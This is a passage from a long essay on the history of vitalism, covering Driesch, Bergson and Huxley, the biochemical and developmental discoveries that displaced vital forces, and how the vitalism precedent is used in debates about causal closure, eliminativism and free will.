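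If *E* were a machine, meaning a definite arrangement of physical parts, cells 1 to 6 would have to contain all of it, because they can build a whole animal. So would cells 5 to 10, and any other piece that can do the same. Cell 5 would then have to be part of many different machines and do a different job in each. A phonograph is not built this way, and it stops working if it is cut in half. Driesch concluded that *E* could not be any kind of machine that physics and chemistry allow. He called *E* entelechy, a term he took from Aristotle.

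The weak step in Driesch's argument is the claim about every possible machine. He assumed that each part of a machine changes independently of the others, so that the total effect is the sum of separate effects. But cells respond to one another, and embryologists later explained much of what he had found by chemical gradients across the embryo. In 1908 the American zoologist Charles Child also disputed Driesch's description of the facts. He argued that the cells are never exactly alike, since each keeps some trace of its history, and that small pieces reproduce the proportions of the whole only roughly and only above a certain size.

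Driesch thought entelechy worked by holding back chemical reactions that would otherwise happen and letting them go ahead at the right moment, much as in the analogies of the trigger and the sluice. He did not consider it a form of energy. He compared it to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and shutting a tiny door.

The American zoologist Herbert Jennings argued that if entelechy exists, two physically identical eggs could develop differently, and experimenters could never find the cause in the eggs. The philosopher Arthur Lovejoy answered in 1911 that Jennings had misunderstood the theory. *Vitalism: Some Historical and Contemporary Issues* (Ariew and da Silva, 2022) describes how Jennings settled the matter by quoting a letter from Driesch, who accepted "experimental indeterminism". Driesch wrote that even complete knowledge of the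 physics and chemistry of a living system would not completely characterise it.

Driesch therefore denied causal closure, but this doesn't amount to freedom, because an entelechy that produces the same normal sea urchin every time seems to have very little choice.

### Time treated as space

Henri Bergson took up free will before biology. He wrote *Time and Free Will* between 1883 and 1887 and published it in 1889, when the arguments over energy and the will were still recent.

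In *Time and Free Will*, Bergson complained that people picture time as a line. To count the strokes of a bell, they set the strokes side by side in their minds. Lived time, which he called duration, is more like a tune, in which each note takes its character from the notes before it and holding one note too long changes the whole phrase. Bergson thought that a person's thoughts and feelings run into one another in the same way, each carrying the past with it.

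Bergson argued that determinists break this process up into separate states, such as a desire and a fear, and then ask which was stronger. Their opponents make the same mistake when they say that exactly the same states could have led to either of two acts. He thought both sides pictured a choice as a path that forks at a point O towards X and Y. The determinist says that whoever took the path to X had to take it, and the defender of free will says that Y was open. Bergson objected that this picture is drawn after the decision and leaves out how the person and the options both change during the hesitation, until a decision grows out of it. For him an act is free when it expresses the whole personality, and he thought that few acts do.

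He also argued that nobody could predict such an act. Suppose Paul wants to foresee what Peter will decide. To know how much each of Peter's experiences mattered to him, Paul would have to live through all of them at Peter's own pace. By then he would be Peter, making the decision instead of predicting it.

This is a good objection to a psychology that treats motives like weights on a scale. It is a much weaker objection to determinism, which could be true even if the mind had no separable states and nobody could predict what it would do.

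Bergson also needs duration to affect what the body does, which brings back the problem of energy. He replied that the law of conservation makes sense for systems whose parts can return to their earlier positions. A conscious being cannot go back, because it remembers. In such a being, he thought, time itself may act as a cause. Tahar (2022), in *Bergson's vitalisms*, points out that he was already wondering whether this also applied to organisms. The past, he wrote, is "a reality perhaps for living bodies, and certainly for conscious beings". By 1907 he was making the claim about living bodies without the "perhaps".

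### The eye of the scallop

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Bergson asked how evolution can produce anything new. A strict mechanist thinks a powerful enough mind could have calculated every species from an early state of the universe. Someone who thinks evolution carries out a plan believes the plan included every species from the start. Bergson objected that on both views the future is settled in advance and the passage of time adds nothing.

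Bergson's main evidence was the eye. A scallop is a mollusc, but its eye has a retina, a cornea and a lens, like a human eye. The ancestors of molluscs and vertebrates had separated long before either line had an eye this complex. In *Creative Evolution*, Bergson went through the available explanations of how both lines could have developed one.

If evolution works on tiny accidental variations, as Darwin thought, then a long series of accidents must have happened in much the same order in two separate lines, with all the parts of the eye working together throughout. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries believed that evolution proceeds by sudden large changes. This requires fewer coincidences but greater ones, because the retina, the lens and the nerves must all change together without ruining the animal's sight. The German zoologist Theodor Eimer thought that light had directly shaped the eye.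 Bergson answered that light can leave an impression on living matter, as it does on a photographic plate, but that this doesn't explain how the plate turned into a camera.

That left the followers of Lamarck, who believed that animals make efforts and pass the results on to their offspring. Bergson thought effort was the right sort of cause, but he doubted that animals often pass on what they acquire, or that any individual's effort could build something so complicated. He concluded that the effort must be deeper than the individual's and belong to the germ cells, from which each new generation grows. This led him to "an original impetus of life, passing from one generation of germs to the following", the élan vital.

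Bergson illustrated the élan vital with a hand pushing through iron filings. When the hand stops, the filings lie in a complicated pattern around it. One simple movement produced the whole pattern, which depends on how far the hand got. Onlookers who cannot see the hand may explain each filing's position by the filings next to it, as mechanists would, or suppose that somebody planned the arrangement. Similarly, he thought, the complexity of an eye depends on how far life has pushed towards vision, which is further in vertebrates than in a creature with only a spot of pigment.

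Bergson underrated natural selection. Although variations may arise by accident, selection will tend to preserve those that sharpen the image in any lineage that benefits from sight. The scallop and vertebrate eyes are also less alike than he supposed, since the scallop focuses light mostly with a mirror behind the retina rather than with its lens. Biologists have since found that eyes in very different animals develop using some of the same genes, inherited from a common ancestor. The coincidence he wanted to explain was therefore much smaller than it looked in 1907.

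### Indetermination and liberty

Bergson explicitly linked the élan vital, or impetus of life, to freedom. He wrote in *Creative Evolution* that the role of life is "to insert some indetermination into matter". He identified matter with necessity, and said that the impetus of life seizes on it and tries to introduce "the largest possible amount of indetermination and liberty".

In Bergson's account, life does this by accumulating energy and releasing it when needed. It cannot create energy, or creates too little for any instrument to detect. Plants store energy from sunlight, and animals take it from plants and use it to move, which takes no more effort to start than pulling a trigger. Bergson had arrived at Maxwell's comparison, and du Bois-Reymond's objection applies to it as before.

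In a very simple animal, a stimulus leads more or less directly to a response. A more complex nervous system opens several paths from the same stimulus, and Bergson called such a system "a veritable reservoir of indetermination". He thought this development had gone furthest in human beings, whose brains can set one habit against another and so escape from both. On this account, human freedom is the most developed form of something living things have done since life began.

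The two ideas were therefore parts of one system, but Bergson's case for freedom did not depend on the élan vital. He had argued for freedom from the experience of deciding in 1889, eighteen years earlier, and he later described life by analogy with consciousness. Refuting the élan vital removes his account of where freedom came from but leaves the earlier argument about as strong as it was. A complete mechanistic explanation of decisions would damage his position more, because duration would then have no effect on what people do.

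### The lectures of 1911 and 1913

By this time Bergson was famous well beyond philosophy. When he visited Britain in 1911, about three hundred people came to hear him lecture in French at Oxford, and one of his London lectures on the soul filled the theatre (Herring 2018, *Great is Darwin and Bergson his poet*).

In February 1913 Bergson gave twelve lectures at Columbia University. He had asked for a small seminar room, but the university gave him a theatre with more than three hundred seats. He gave the first lecture, "Spiritualité et Liberté", in French and almost in a whisper. On 4 February he lectured on free will and determinism, again in French and barely audible. About two thousand people tried to get in, and hundreds had to stay outside. According to legend, the crowd caused Broadway's first traffic jam.

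It is hard to know exactly why the audiences came. Nearly all the Columbia lectures were overcrowded, and some people surely went because everyone else was going. But Bergson's subjects in London and New York were the soul, spirit and liberty, and very few listeners can have cared much about biological details such as the eyes of molluscs. Many probably wanted to hear that they were not automata, and Bergson could tell them so as a philosopher who had read the biologists.

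### A force, an image or a label

Readers have never agreed on what the élan vital was meant to be. Ariew and da Silva describe it as a vital force or impulse responsible for the creation of all species. The biologist Jacques Monod called Bergson the most illustrious promoter of a metaphysical vitalism. Several recent scholars think this is a misreading.

They have some good evidence. Bergson wrote that the impetus "is only an image", though he added that no image from the physical world would come closer. He described life as "consciousness launched into matter", but elsewhere he said more carefully that it was *as if* a current of consciousness had entered matter. Tahar concludes that in *Creative Evolution* the élan vital is a heuristic that gathers what biologists had not yet explained and suggests where they might look. She thinks Bergson changed his use of it in *The Two Sources of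 Morality and Religion* (1932), where the impetus of life becomes an impetus of love and leads to God. Bartusiak (2024), in *H. Bergson on the Problem of Origin of Life*, also reads the élan as non-spiritual and argues that Bergson assumed a natural origin of life on earth.

Tano Posteraro, in another chapter of Donohue and Wolfe's collection, calls the élan vital a tendency and contrasts it with entelechy. Driesch wanted to explain how each organism keeps itself whole, but Bergson denied that any organism is completely whole. Its cells have some independence, and it began as part of its parents' bodies, as they did of theirs, so the search for where an individual's vital principle starts leads back to the first living things. He also mocked the idea of a vital principle that watches over the cells like a foreman over "little workers", correcting whatever they neglect. If there is any such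 principle, he thought, it belongs to life as a whole. In a letter to Lovejoy, he accepted being called a vitalist on that condition.

So Bergson was not a vitalist of Driesch's kind. The claim that he offered no explanation is harder to accept. He introduced the élan vital because he thought every other account of the eye had failed, and he called it "the fundamental cause of variations", at least of those that accumulate and create new species. A mere image cannot cause anything. Bergson seems to have treated the élan vital as a cause when he was arguing against Darwinians and to have called it an image when he was being careful.

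Anticipating critics, Bergson conceded that the vital principle may not explain much, but wrote that it is at least "a sort of label affixed to our ignorance", whereas mechanism invites people to ignore their ignorance. This is a fair defence of admitting ignorance, but it does not justify using the label as a cause.

### The *élan locomotif*

The English biologist Julian Huxley made the best-known version of this complaint. In *Essays of a Biologist* (1923), he wrote that saying the élan vital explains biological progress is like saying an *élan locomotif* explains the movement of a train. He called Bergson "a good poet but a bad scientist" who disposed of a difficulty by giving it a long name.

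Huxley had once been an admirer. Herring has traced how he acknowledged a large debt to Bergson in his first book, *The Individual in the Animal Kingdom* (1912), and received a warm letter from him in return. In about 1916 Huxley wrote in a notebook, "Great is Darwin, and Bergson his poet". Herring argues that he meant "good poet" sincerely, since he wrote poetry himself and in the same passage of 1923 called Bergson's vision of evolution as a single process "unsurpassed". On her reading, Huxley had always gone to Bergson for a description of evolution and to Darwin for an explanation. (By 1970 he was less generous, and his memoirs dismiss the élan vital as "unscientific and pseudo-mystical".)

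Huxley's alternative to the *élan vital* shows why the comparison with the train works. He argued that at any time there are ways of living that no creature has yet taken up, such as life on dry land before vertebrates reached it. Variations occur in every direction, and those that open up one of these ways of living give their possessors an unusual advantage. Some lineages therefore keep moving to new levels, while many others stay as they are or degenerate. Huxley called this a "biological pressure" and admitted that this phrase, too, was only an analogy. But he could explain what produced the pressure and why it acted slowly, just as an engineer can explain a train's motion by describing its boiler and pistons, without needing an *élan locomotif*.

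The jibe is a weaker objection to *Time and Free Will*. Bergson's argument there starts from the experience of making a decision, and anyone who disagrees has to show either that he described the experience wrongly or that it is misleading. He did not introduce freedom as a hidden cause of people's actions, the way he later introduced the élan vital as a cause of variations.

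## How vitalism was abandoned, 1897–1970

When Julian Huxley joked about an *élan locomotif* in 1923, no biologist could explain a living cell as fully as an engineer could explain a locomotive. Biologists had already begun to work out the missing explanation, and they found most of it over the next half-century. Each of their findings counted against only one or two of the several claims vitalists had made about what physics and chemistry could never explain.

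### Yeast juice and unfertilised eggs

Living yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. Louis Pasteur called this fermentation "an act correlated with the life and organization of the yeast cells". He had some reason to, because although chemists knew of substances that act outside cells, such as one in malt that turns starch into sugar, every attempt to separate fermentation from living yeast had failed.

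In 1897, the German chemist Eduard Buchner succeeded in fermenting sugar without living yeast. *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells* describes his method. He mixed 1,000 grams of brewers' yeast with the same weight of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock, and rubbed the mixture until the sand had torn the cells open and the mixture was moist and plastic. He then added 100 grams of water and pressed out the juice, which fermented sugar.

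Some critics suggested that living fragments of the cells had survived in the juice. Buchner's paper reports that the juice no longer acted on cane sugar after five days in a half-filled bottle, which could mean that something in it had died. But an unstable chemical would also stop working after a while, and Buchner attributed fermentation to a substance he named zymase, one of the catalysts now called enzymes. In his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*, Buchner (1907) placed the work on the boundary between animate and inanimate nature.

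After this, nobody could easily maintain that fermentation requires a living cell. A vitalist could still point out that living yeast had made the zymase, just as Wöhler's critics could point to where his ingredients came from.

In 1899 the German-born physiologist Jacques Loeb disproved a different claim, that an egg needs some life-giving principle from the sperm before it can develop. He left unfertilised sea urchin eggs for about two hours in sea water with extra magnesium chloride, then returned them to ordinary sea water. Some of them grew into swimming larvae, which showed that a salt solution could start development without sperm.

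That same year Driesch, who had worked on the same kind of animal, gave up looking for a mechanism of development. The two men were not really in conflict, because Loeb had found a chemical way to start an egg developing, while Driesch wanted to know what guides it afterwards. Loeb's eggs were also already alive, so his experiment explained very little about how they were organised.

### Crystals and a cycle

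For some time nobody knew what enzymes were. Richard Willstätter, a leading German chemist, thought the proteins in enzyme preparations merely carried the true enzymes. He was not defending vitalism, but while the active agent in a cell remained unidentified, a vitalist could suppose it was not an ordinary chemical.

In 1926 the American chemist James Sumner extracted the enzyme urease from jack beans and crystallised it. Urease breaks down urea, the compound Wöhler had made a century before. Sumner's crystals were protein, and they broke down urea as the enzyme does. Since crystals form when large numbers of identical molecules pack together regularly, it was hard to believe that these also contained some further agent. Even so, many chemists remained doubtful until John Northrop crystallised the digestive enzyme pepsin in 1930 and two other enzymes soon afterwards. In 1965 a group led by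 David Phillips published the structure of lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white, in enough detail to show the groove where it holds the molecule it cuts.

The next step was to explain how enzymes work together. Hans Krebs and William Johnson used minced pigeon breast to study how muscle burns food. In 1937 they reported that a small amount of citrate made the muscle take up much more oxygen than it would need to burn the citrate. The muscle therefore had to be remaking the citrate as it used it up.

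In the modern version of their explanation, a two-carbon fragment of food joins a four-carbon acid, oxaloacetate, to make six-carbon citrate. Over several further steps, two carbon atoms leave as carbon dioxide, and the cell captures some of the energy. These steps leave oxaloacetate, which can join another fragment. Each compound in the cycle is the product of one reaction and an ingredient of another.

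The citric acid cycle resembles the "circle of action" that La Caze saw in the living body. Ordinary enzymes carry out every step, which counts against the idea that a body needs a special force to keep such a circle going. The cycle is still consistent with the Montpellier physicians' more modest view that living bodies have a distinctive organisation. Biochemists had found an example of that organisation and explained it.

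### How the answer to Driesch's puzzle works

Biochemistry did not answer Driesch's two arguments about machines. One started from the fact that a single cell in a young ovary divides repeatedly, and each resulting egg can produce a whole animal. Driesch could not see how anyone could divide a machine hundreds of times and still have a complete machine in every piece.

James Watson and Francis Crick's structure of DNA, published in 1953, suggested an answer. DNA has two strands, and its four chemical bases pair in a fixed way, A with T and G with C. If one strand has the sequence ATGC, the opposite strand has TACG. When the strands separate, each has the information needed to build the other. A cell copies its instructions this way before it divides, so it doesn't have to cut them in half.

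Driesch's other argument concerned the embryo, where something must make one cell become gut and another skin even if every cell has the same genes. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how identical genes can behave differently. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has genes for digesting milk sugar but hardly uses them without it, because a protein sits on the DNA and blocks them. When milk sugar arrives, a compound derived from it detaches the protein, and the cell starts to make the enzymes that digest it. As Bolduc notes in Donohue and Wolfe's collection, Jacob and Monod later proposed circuits of such genes that could make cells with the same DNA develop differently.

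The cells of an embryo also need some way of detecting their position. In the 1920s, Hans Spemann's group in Germany had exchanged pieces of young newt embryos, swapping one that would have formed part of the nervous system with one that would have formed gills. Each piece developed to suit its new surroundings. Hilde Mangold then transplanted a piece of the upper lip of the opening where the gut begins to form, and it made the surrounding tissue of its host build a second embryo. Spemann called this region the organizer.

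In 1969 the British biologist Lewis Wolpert used the French flag to illustrate the general problem. He asked how a row of cells could always form a blue, a white and a red third, however many cells it lost. He proposed that each cell first receives information about its position and then uses its genes to interpret that information.

A simple version of this idea solves Driesch's problem of the twelve cells. Suppose that a chemical signal has strength 1 at the front end of the row and 0 at the back, and falls evenly in between. At distance *l* from the front of a row of length *s*, its strength is

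*c* = 1 − *l*/*s*

Let every cell follow the same rule. It forms part of the front if *c* is above 2/3, part of the middle if *c* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and part of the back if *c* is below 1/3. The centre of cell 5 is 4.5 cell-widths from the front:

- In the whole row, *c* = 1 − 4.5/12 ≈ 0.63, so cell 5 joins the middle.
- If only cells 1 to 6 remain, *c* = 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25, so it joins the back.
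- If only cells 5 to 10 remain, its centre is half a cell-width from the new front. Then *c* = 1 − 0.5/6 ≈ 0.92, so it joins the front.

Driesch thought no machine could produce these results. He took the *E* in his formula to be entelechy, but here it is a rule that every cell can carry in its genes, together with whatever sets the signal at the two ends. When the row is cut, each piece still has many complete copies of the rule.

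The cut does destroy the gradient, so the cells at the new end have to start behaving like an end. Driesch had got stuck on this point in 1895, and Wolpert did not know the chemical details either. Biologists later found good examples of cells that respond to gradients. In the fruit fly, a protein called Bicoid is most concentrated at the front of the embryo, and different concentrations switch on different genes. (Half a fruit fly embryo does not form a whole fly, so this example supports only part of the answer.)

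Embryologists also found that sea urchin embryos are less remarkable than Driesch had believed. The first two divisions of the egg run from top to bottom, so each of the first four cells gets some of the top and some of the bottom. When the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius separated the top half of an early embryo from the bottom half, the top half did not form a normal larva. Spemann concluded that perhaps no embryo was exactly harmonious or equipotential in Driesch's sense, although he still considered the problem real.

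The modern answer is close to the theory of signals that Driesch gave up, which also assumed that every nucleus contains everything needed for development. He had concluded from a gap in that theory that no mechanism could exist.

In 1985 Wolpert identified *E* with the genetic programme in each cell. Some theorists of biology have complained that a "genetic programme" is as animistic as an entelechy, and the phrase can conceal ignorance. But biologists can identify genes and signals, alter them one at a time and see what happens to the embryo, and Driesch never proposed anything comparable for entelechy.

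### What entelechy predicted

Some philosophers objected to entelechy for reasons that did not depend on any of these discoveries. The logical empiricists, a movement centred on Vienna between the wars, wanted scientific claims to make a difference to what people can observe. Philipp Frank, later a member of the group, wrote in 1908 that Driesch had shown that biologists could assume a special factor in living things, but not that they had to, since nobody can foresee every hidden combination of ordinary factors.

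Rudolf Carnap put the objection more sharply in 1966. Driesch had not explained how the entelechy of an oak differs from that of a goat, or in what conditions an entelechy grows stronger or weaker. He had given no laws, so entelechy didn't help biologists predict anything they couldn't already predict. Magnetism is also invisible, but physicists can calculate how a magnet will deflect a compass needle.

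Driesch credited entelechy with the whole larvae he got from sea urchins. For cases like Roux's half-embryos from frogs, he suggested that physical obstacles, such as the consistency of the egg, might get in the way. This was quite possible, but he had no rule for when an entelechy would overcome an obstacle, so he could have accepted either result in either animal.

In another chapter of Donohue and Wolfe's collection, Bohang Chen prefers Carnap's objection to vitalism over the usual modern one, which is that vitalism must be false because everything is physical. Chen thinks the usual objection assumes what it should prove. On his account, entelechy was an unsuccessful scientific theory that would have been respectable if Driesch had found laws for it. This seems right, and fairer to Driesch, who denied that his theory was mystical or metaphysical.

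Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related criticism in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, where he uses "élan vital" to mean any vital force, not just Bergson's. He argues that people who explain the movement of a hand by an élan vital may feel they understand it, but they still can't predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it. He lists four signs of a mysterious answer: it stops curiosity instead of guiding expectations, it describes no mechanism, its supporters are proud of how far the phenomenon is beyond ordinary science, and the phenomenon remains as mysterious as before.

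Entelechy clearly shows the second sign, since Driesch said that it had no spatial parts. Whether it shows the first is more doubtful, because although Driesch gradually gave up experiments and became a professor of philosophy, he did not stop other people's inquiries. Bolduc shows that his formulation of the problem guided several of them, so stating the problem well apparently helped biology even though entelechy was a bad answer to it. Charles Child criticized Driesch, yet he presented his own theory of metabolic gradients as the mechanistic alternative to entelechy. Spemann adopted the problem openly, and Wolpert built it into his French flag model.

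Vitalism was also not compatible with every possible observation. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay points out that even a theory that makes no detailed predictions rules out the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. Driesch's case depended on there being no such explanation, and this assumption turned out to be wrong.

### Refuted, empty or left with nothing to do

Different parts of vitalism therefore failed in different ways. Experiments refuted the claims that chemists could not make organic compounds and that fermentation needs living cells. They also refuted Driesch's premise that no physical system could rebuild itself from a part. Refuting that premise required only one plausible mechanism.

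The entelechy itself is harder to refute. Someone could still believe that entelechies act in sea urchins, in perfect agreement with the genes and the signals, and nobody could prove them wrong. But the only argument for entelechy was that embryos could not develop without it, so there is no longer any reason to believe in it. As Carnap complained, the idea was nearly empty from the beginning. It made no definite predictions of its own, so it had no other support once biologists could explain development without it.

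Bergson's élan vital was abandoned as a cause of variations in much the same way, since mutation and natural selection left it nothing to explain. When he meant it only as an image, he made no claim that could be refuted. The organisational vitalism of Montpellier survived best, since biologists accepted much of it, though they stopped calling it vitalism.

### From physiology to causal closure

These results also changed what philosophers thought about the mind. David Papineau traces the history in several works, including *Naturalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the early seventeenth century, the mechanical philosophers thought that a piece of matter could be moved only by another piece bumping into it. Newton allowed forces that act at a distance and set no limit on how many kinds there were. His followers added vital and mental forces to gravity and magnetism. In the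 nineteenth century, the conservation of energy required any such forces to obey strict laws but did not exclude them.

Biologists ruled out special forces in living bodies in the twentieth century. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, argues that the most important evidence came from physiology and molecular biology, not from physics. If special forces existed, researchers who studied muscles, nerves and the insides of cells in detail should have noticed effects that ordinary forces could not explain, but they found none. By about 1950 most scientists had stopped believing in special forces, and philosophers soon began to argue from causal closure that the mind must be physical.

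Work on the nerve impulse shows how strong this evidence could be. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley (Julian's half-brother) published equations for the currents of sodium and potassium that cross the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They had measured these currents while controlling the fibre's voltage, and from the measurements they calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second along a fibre whose voltage was not controlled. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second. No one had any reason to attribute the difference to a vital force, although one could conceivably have caused it.

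This is much better evidence than the nineteenth-century argument from energy, though it still requires some extrapolation. Physiologists in the 1950s understood how a nerve fibre carries an impulse, but they knew very little about how a brain makes a decision. They assumed that the brain contains nothing fundamentally different from its cells, and they have found no reason since to think otherwise.

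The philosopher Sophie Gibb raises a different objection in *Physical Determinability*. She argues that even if there is no special mental energy, causal closure follows from the conservation of energy only with two further assumptions. The first is that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some. The philosopher C. D. Broad had suggested in 1925 that a mental event might redistribute energy without supplying any, by prompting a transfer between physical events. The second assumption is that something non-physical could affect a physical system only by changing the amount or distribution of its energy or momentum.

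Gibb rejects the second assumption. She believes that mental events act as "double preventers", which prevent something that would have prevented something else. For example, a wedge that holds a door open lets a cat in without pushing it, because the wedge stops the door from shutting the cat out. In the same way, a decision might let an arm move by preventing whatever would have stopped it, without adding energy to the nerves or muscles.

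Gibb is right that the argument from energy has a gap, but the physiological evidence, which she sets aside rather than disputes, makes the gap hard to fill. Suppose a signal in the brain would have blocked the movement, but a non-physical decision prevents the signal. Then the cells that should have sent it must fail to do so, even though they were in the physical condition in which they usually send it. Physiologists could in principle detect this failure, just as they could detect a special force.

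If Papineau's history is correct, scientists abandoned vital forces and special mental forces for largely the same reason. This is the best historical support for comparing free will with vitalism, but it applies only to free will understood as an extra influence on the body.

### Crick and his opponents

Crick declared victory over vitalism in three lectures in Seattle in February 1966. Erik Peterson, in another chapter of Donohue and Wolfe's collection, explains that they took place in a high school because an earthquake had wrecked the university's largest lecture hall. The university had offered Crick a Presbyterian church instead, but he worried that a lecture against vitalism would offend the church authorities.

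Crick thought vitalists could still defend their view in three areas: the border between the living and the non-living, the origin of life, and consciousness. He believed they had nearly lost the first and would lose the second once somebody built a cell from non-living parts. He expected this by the end of the twentieth century at the latest, but it did not happen. He conceded that consciousness was harder.

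It was not obvious whom Crick was attacking, since Driesch and Bergson had both died in 1941 and, Peterson finds, the scientists who opposed Crick's reductionism in the 1960s all explicitly rejected vitalism. His chief target was the physicist Walter Elsasser, who believed that living things follow "biotonic" laws that nobody could derive from known physics. Elsasser based this on the number of possible arrangements of matter in a cell. If a mould has a thousand genes that affect how it makes penicillin, and each can be normal or mutated, there are about 10³⁰⁰ combinations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. Elsasser thought no one would ever trace the causes from particle to organism, so biology would always need its own methods.

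This may justify biologists in keeping their own methods, but it does little to support the case for new laws. A pack of cards has about 10⁶⁸ possible orders, yet shuffling can be explained without a special law. But Crick was also wrong to treat Elsasser as a vitalist.

In his *Nature* review of Crick's book of the lectures, the biologist C. H. Waddington asked whether it would count as vitalism if biologists had to postulate something as odd as a quark. He also separated two beliefs that Crick had combined. The first was that no purely physical account could explain how living things behave, and Waddington doubted that many scientists still held it. The second, which he considered irrefutable, was that a description of nerve cells differs logically from the experience of being conscious. Crick admitted in reply that he had never really thought about these matters in detail.

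Waddington belonged to a tradition of biologists who called themselves organicists and had rejected both vitalism and the views of its opponents. The physiologist J. S. Haldane was using the word by 1917, and in the early 1930s Waddington, Joseph Needham, Joseph Woodger and others formed the Theoretical Biology Club in Britain to develop the idea. Organicists accepted that living things contain no special force or substance, but denied that anyone could explain an organism from its parts without considering how the whole is organised and how it affects those parts. They had in mind results like Spemann's transplants, which showed that the same piece of newt can become nerve or gill depending on where it is.

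A mechanistic explanation can include how the parts are arranged, so Wolpert's answer to Driesch should satisfy organicists as well as mechanists. It would conflict only with a stronger organicism, which holds that the whole has powers that no account of the organised parts could explain.

Other opponents of Crick had more practical worries. The biologist Barry Commoner believed that a cell is the simplest thing that can be alive, and that scientists who thought only about molecules would overlook what their chemicals, such as insecticides and herbicides, did to living systems. One can share this worry without believing that biology has laws of its own. Crick himself later called Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, "a very dangerous implement in biology".

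### What happened to life

Biologists kept the word "life" without agreeing on a definition. Living things generally take in energy, maintain themselves, grow, reproduce and pass on their characteristics. Fire spreads and consumes fuel but is not alive, and mules are nearly always sterile even though they are alive. Viruses have genes and evolve, but they can copy themselves only inside a cell, and biologists still disagree about whether they are alive. Crick opened his book by saying that "living" is notoriously difficult to define.

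If life were a special ingredient, these hard cases would matter a great deal, because a virus would either have it or lack it. Most biologists today use "life" as a convenient name for a group of functions that usually occur together, so they can explain how a virus copies itself without first deciding whether it is alive.

Chen disagrees with this view. He argues that biologists have learned about heredity, metabolism and development, which are features of living things, but nothing about life itself. He thinks "the organism is alive" explains no more than "the organism is governed by its entelechy". He is right that calling something alive does not explain what it does. But if someone can already explain how an organism feeds, grows, heals and reproduces, it isn't clear what else there is to discover about life, and hardly any biologists now feel that something is missing.

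The case of vitalism thus has several features that a true parallel would also need:

- People had introduced the vital force to explain what living things do, and their main reason for believing in it was that other explanations seemed to fail.
- Vitalists had named particular things that physics and chemistry could not achieve, such as fermentation without living cells or a whole embryo from half of one, so experimenters could test the claims separately.
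- Scientists found mechanisms that produce these effects. They did more than find physical events that accompany them.
- The vital force was supposed to make a difference of its own to what matter does, and physiologists who looked closely found no such difference.
- When the functions had been explained, almost nobody thought that anything about life was left over.
- People could give up the vital force and still distinguish the living from the dead, practise medicine and care about staying alive, because none of this had depended on it.

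## The vitalism precedent in debates about the mind, 1981–2008

In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland published a parody in which a seventeenth-century vitalist argues against people who deny that vital spirit exists. If they are right, the vitalist says, they have no vital spirit themselves and must be dead. Dead people do not make meaningful statements, so the vitalist concludes that their claim is only noise and needs no answer.

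Churchland was defending eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires as people ordinarily understand them do not exist, and that neuroscientists will eventually explain behaviour without them. Critics said this view was self-refuting, and he replied with the parody. He credited it to his wife, the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who was using it in a paper on whether determinism is self-refuting. So the comparison with vitalism was partly about free will from the beginning.

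### The dead anti-vitalist

The critics argued that nobody can sincerely assert something without believing it. If Churchland sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs, they said, he must believe that, so there is at least one belief and he is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the statement that there are no beliefs does not contradict itself, since it would be true of a universe containing only rocks. Critics say the problem arises when somebody asserts it, because assertion requires belief. Eliminativists answer that this premise belongs to the theory they want to replace. They agree that people make assertions, but think something other than belief accounts for them. Similarly, the anti-vitalist agrees that she is alive and denies only that a vital spirit makes her so.

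The parody shows that a person can reject a theory about something without rejecting the thing itself, but it doesn't show that every argument of this kind fails. If someone denies that oxygen exists, a chemist can reply that the speaker would be dead without it. This is a good reply because there is independent evidence that people need oxygen. Joseph Wayne Smith makes a similar point in his discussion of the Churchlands in *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*. He says that the parody exposes an undefended premise, and that it would not work against a critic who could defend that premise.

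Churchland was also in a weaker position than a modern anti-vitalist, who can explain in some detail what keeps her alive. He had no comparable account of what people do when they assert something without believing it. He imagined that they might one day give up natural language for a system whose strings are neither true nor false. Later he wrote that people need only construct a new framework "and move in". Lockie (2019), in *Preface to this Special Issue on Free Will and Epistemology*, calls this breezy and asks whether it would be habitable. Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, repeats the parody with approval but accepts that critics are right to demand a concrete alternative language.

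The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that if the eliminativists' reasons for denying that beliefs have content are good, they apply equally to sentences. But a sentence without content cannot be false, so eliminativists could no longer say that ordinary claims about belief are false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that his argument depends on a theory of meaning many eliminativists reject, and that the need to find another theory makes eliminativism implausible rather than incoherent. Their reply is a fair defence against the charge of self-refutation, but it does not support eliminativism itself.

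### Can a determinist rationally assert determinism?

The corresponding argument about determinism is much older. Epicurus wrote that someone who says everything happens of necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, because by that view the denial also happens of necessity. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, son of the organicist J. S. Haldane, made a similar argument against materialism. He wrote that if chemical processes in his brain produced his opinions, those opinions were "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic", and he could not know that materialism was true. He retracted the argument in 1954.

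Patricia Churchland criticized the neurophysiologist John Eccles, who thought that if determinism were true, an argument for it would be only the automatic response of a nervous system shaped by genes and conditioning. She answered that determinism implies that people's reasoning has causes, not that they don't reason. Eccles had assumed that reasoning requires an undetermined will, as vitalists assume that life requires a vital spirit.

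The parody works against Eccles. The computer is also a good counterexample, which Karl Popper used against Haldane, despite sympathising with him, in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*. A computer obeys the laws of physics and can still work in full accordance with the laws of logic. When someone adds 2 and 2 on a calculator, the laws of physics determine that it shows 4, but the answer is no less correct.

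Popper then tried to repair Haldane's argument. He argued that computers, brains and textbooks all sometimes make logical mistakes, so the standard that makes something a mistake can't be any of these and must be abstract. He thought materialists could not accept abstract standards, and therefore could not claim that rational argument supports materialism, though he allowed that materialism might be true. Whether or not this argument succeeds against materialism, it does not refute determinism, because a determinist can believe in abstract standards of logic and hold that earlier causes explain why some brains meet them.

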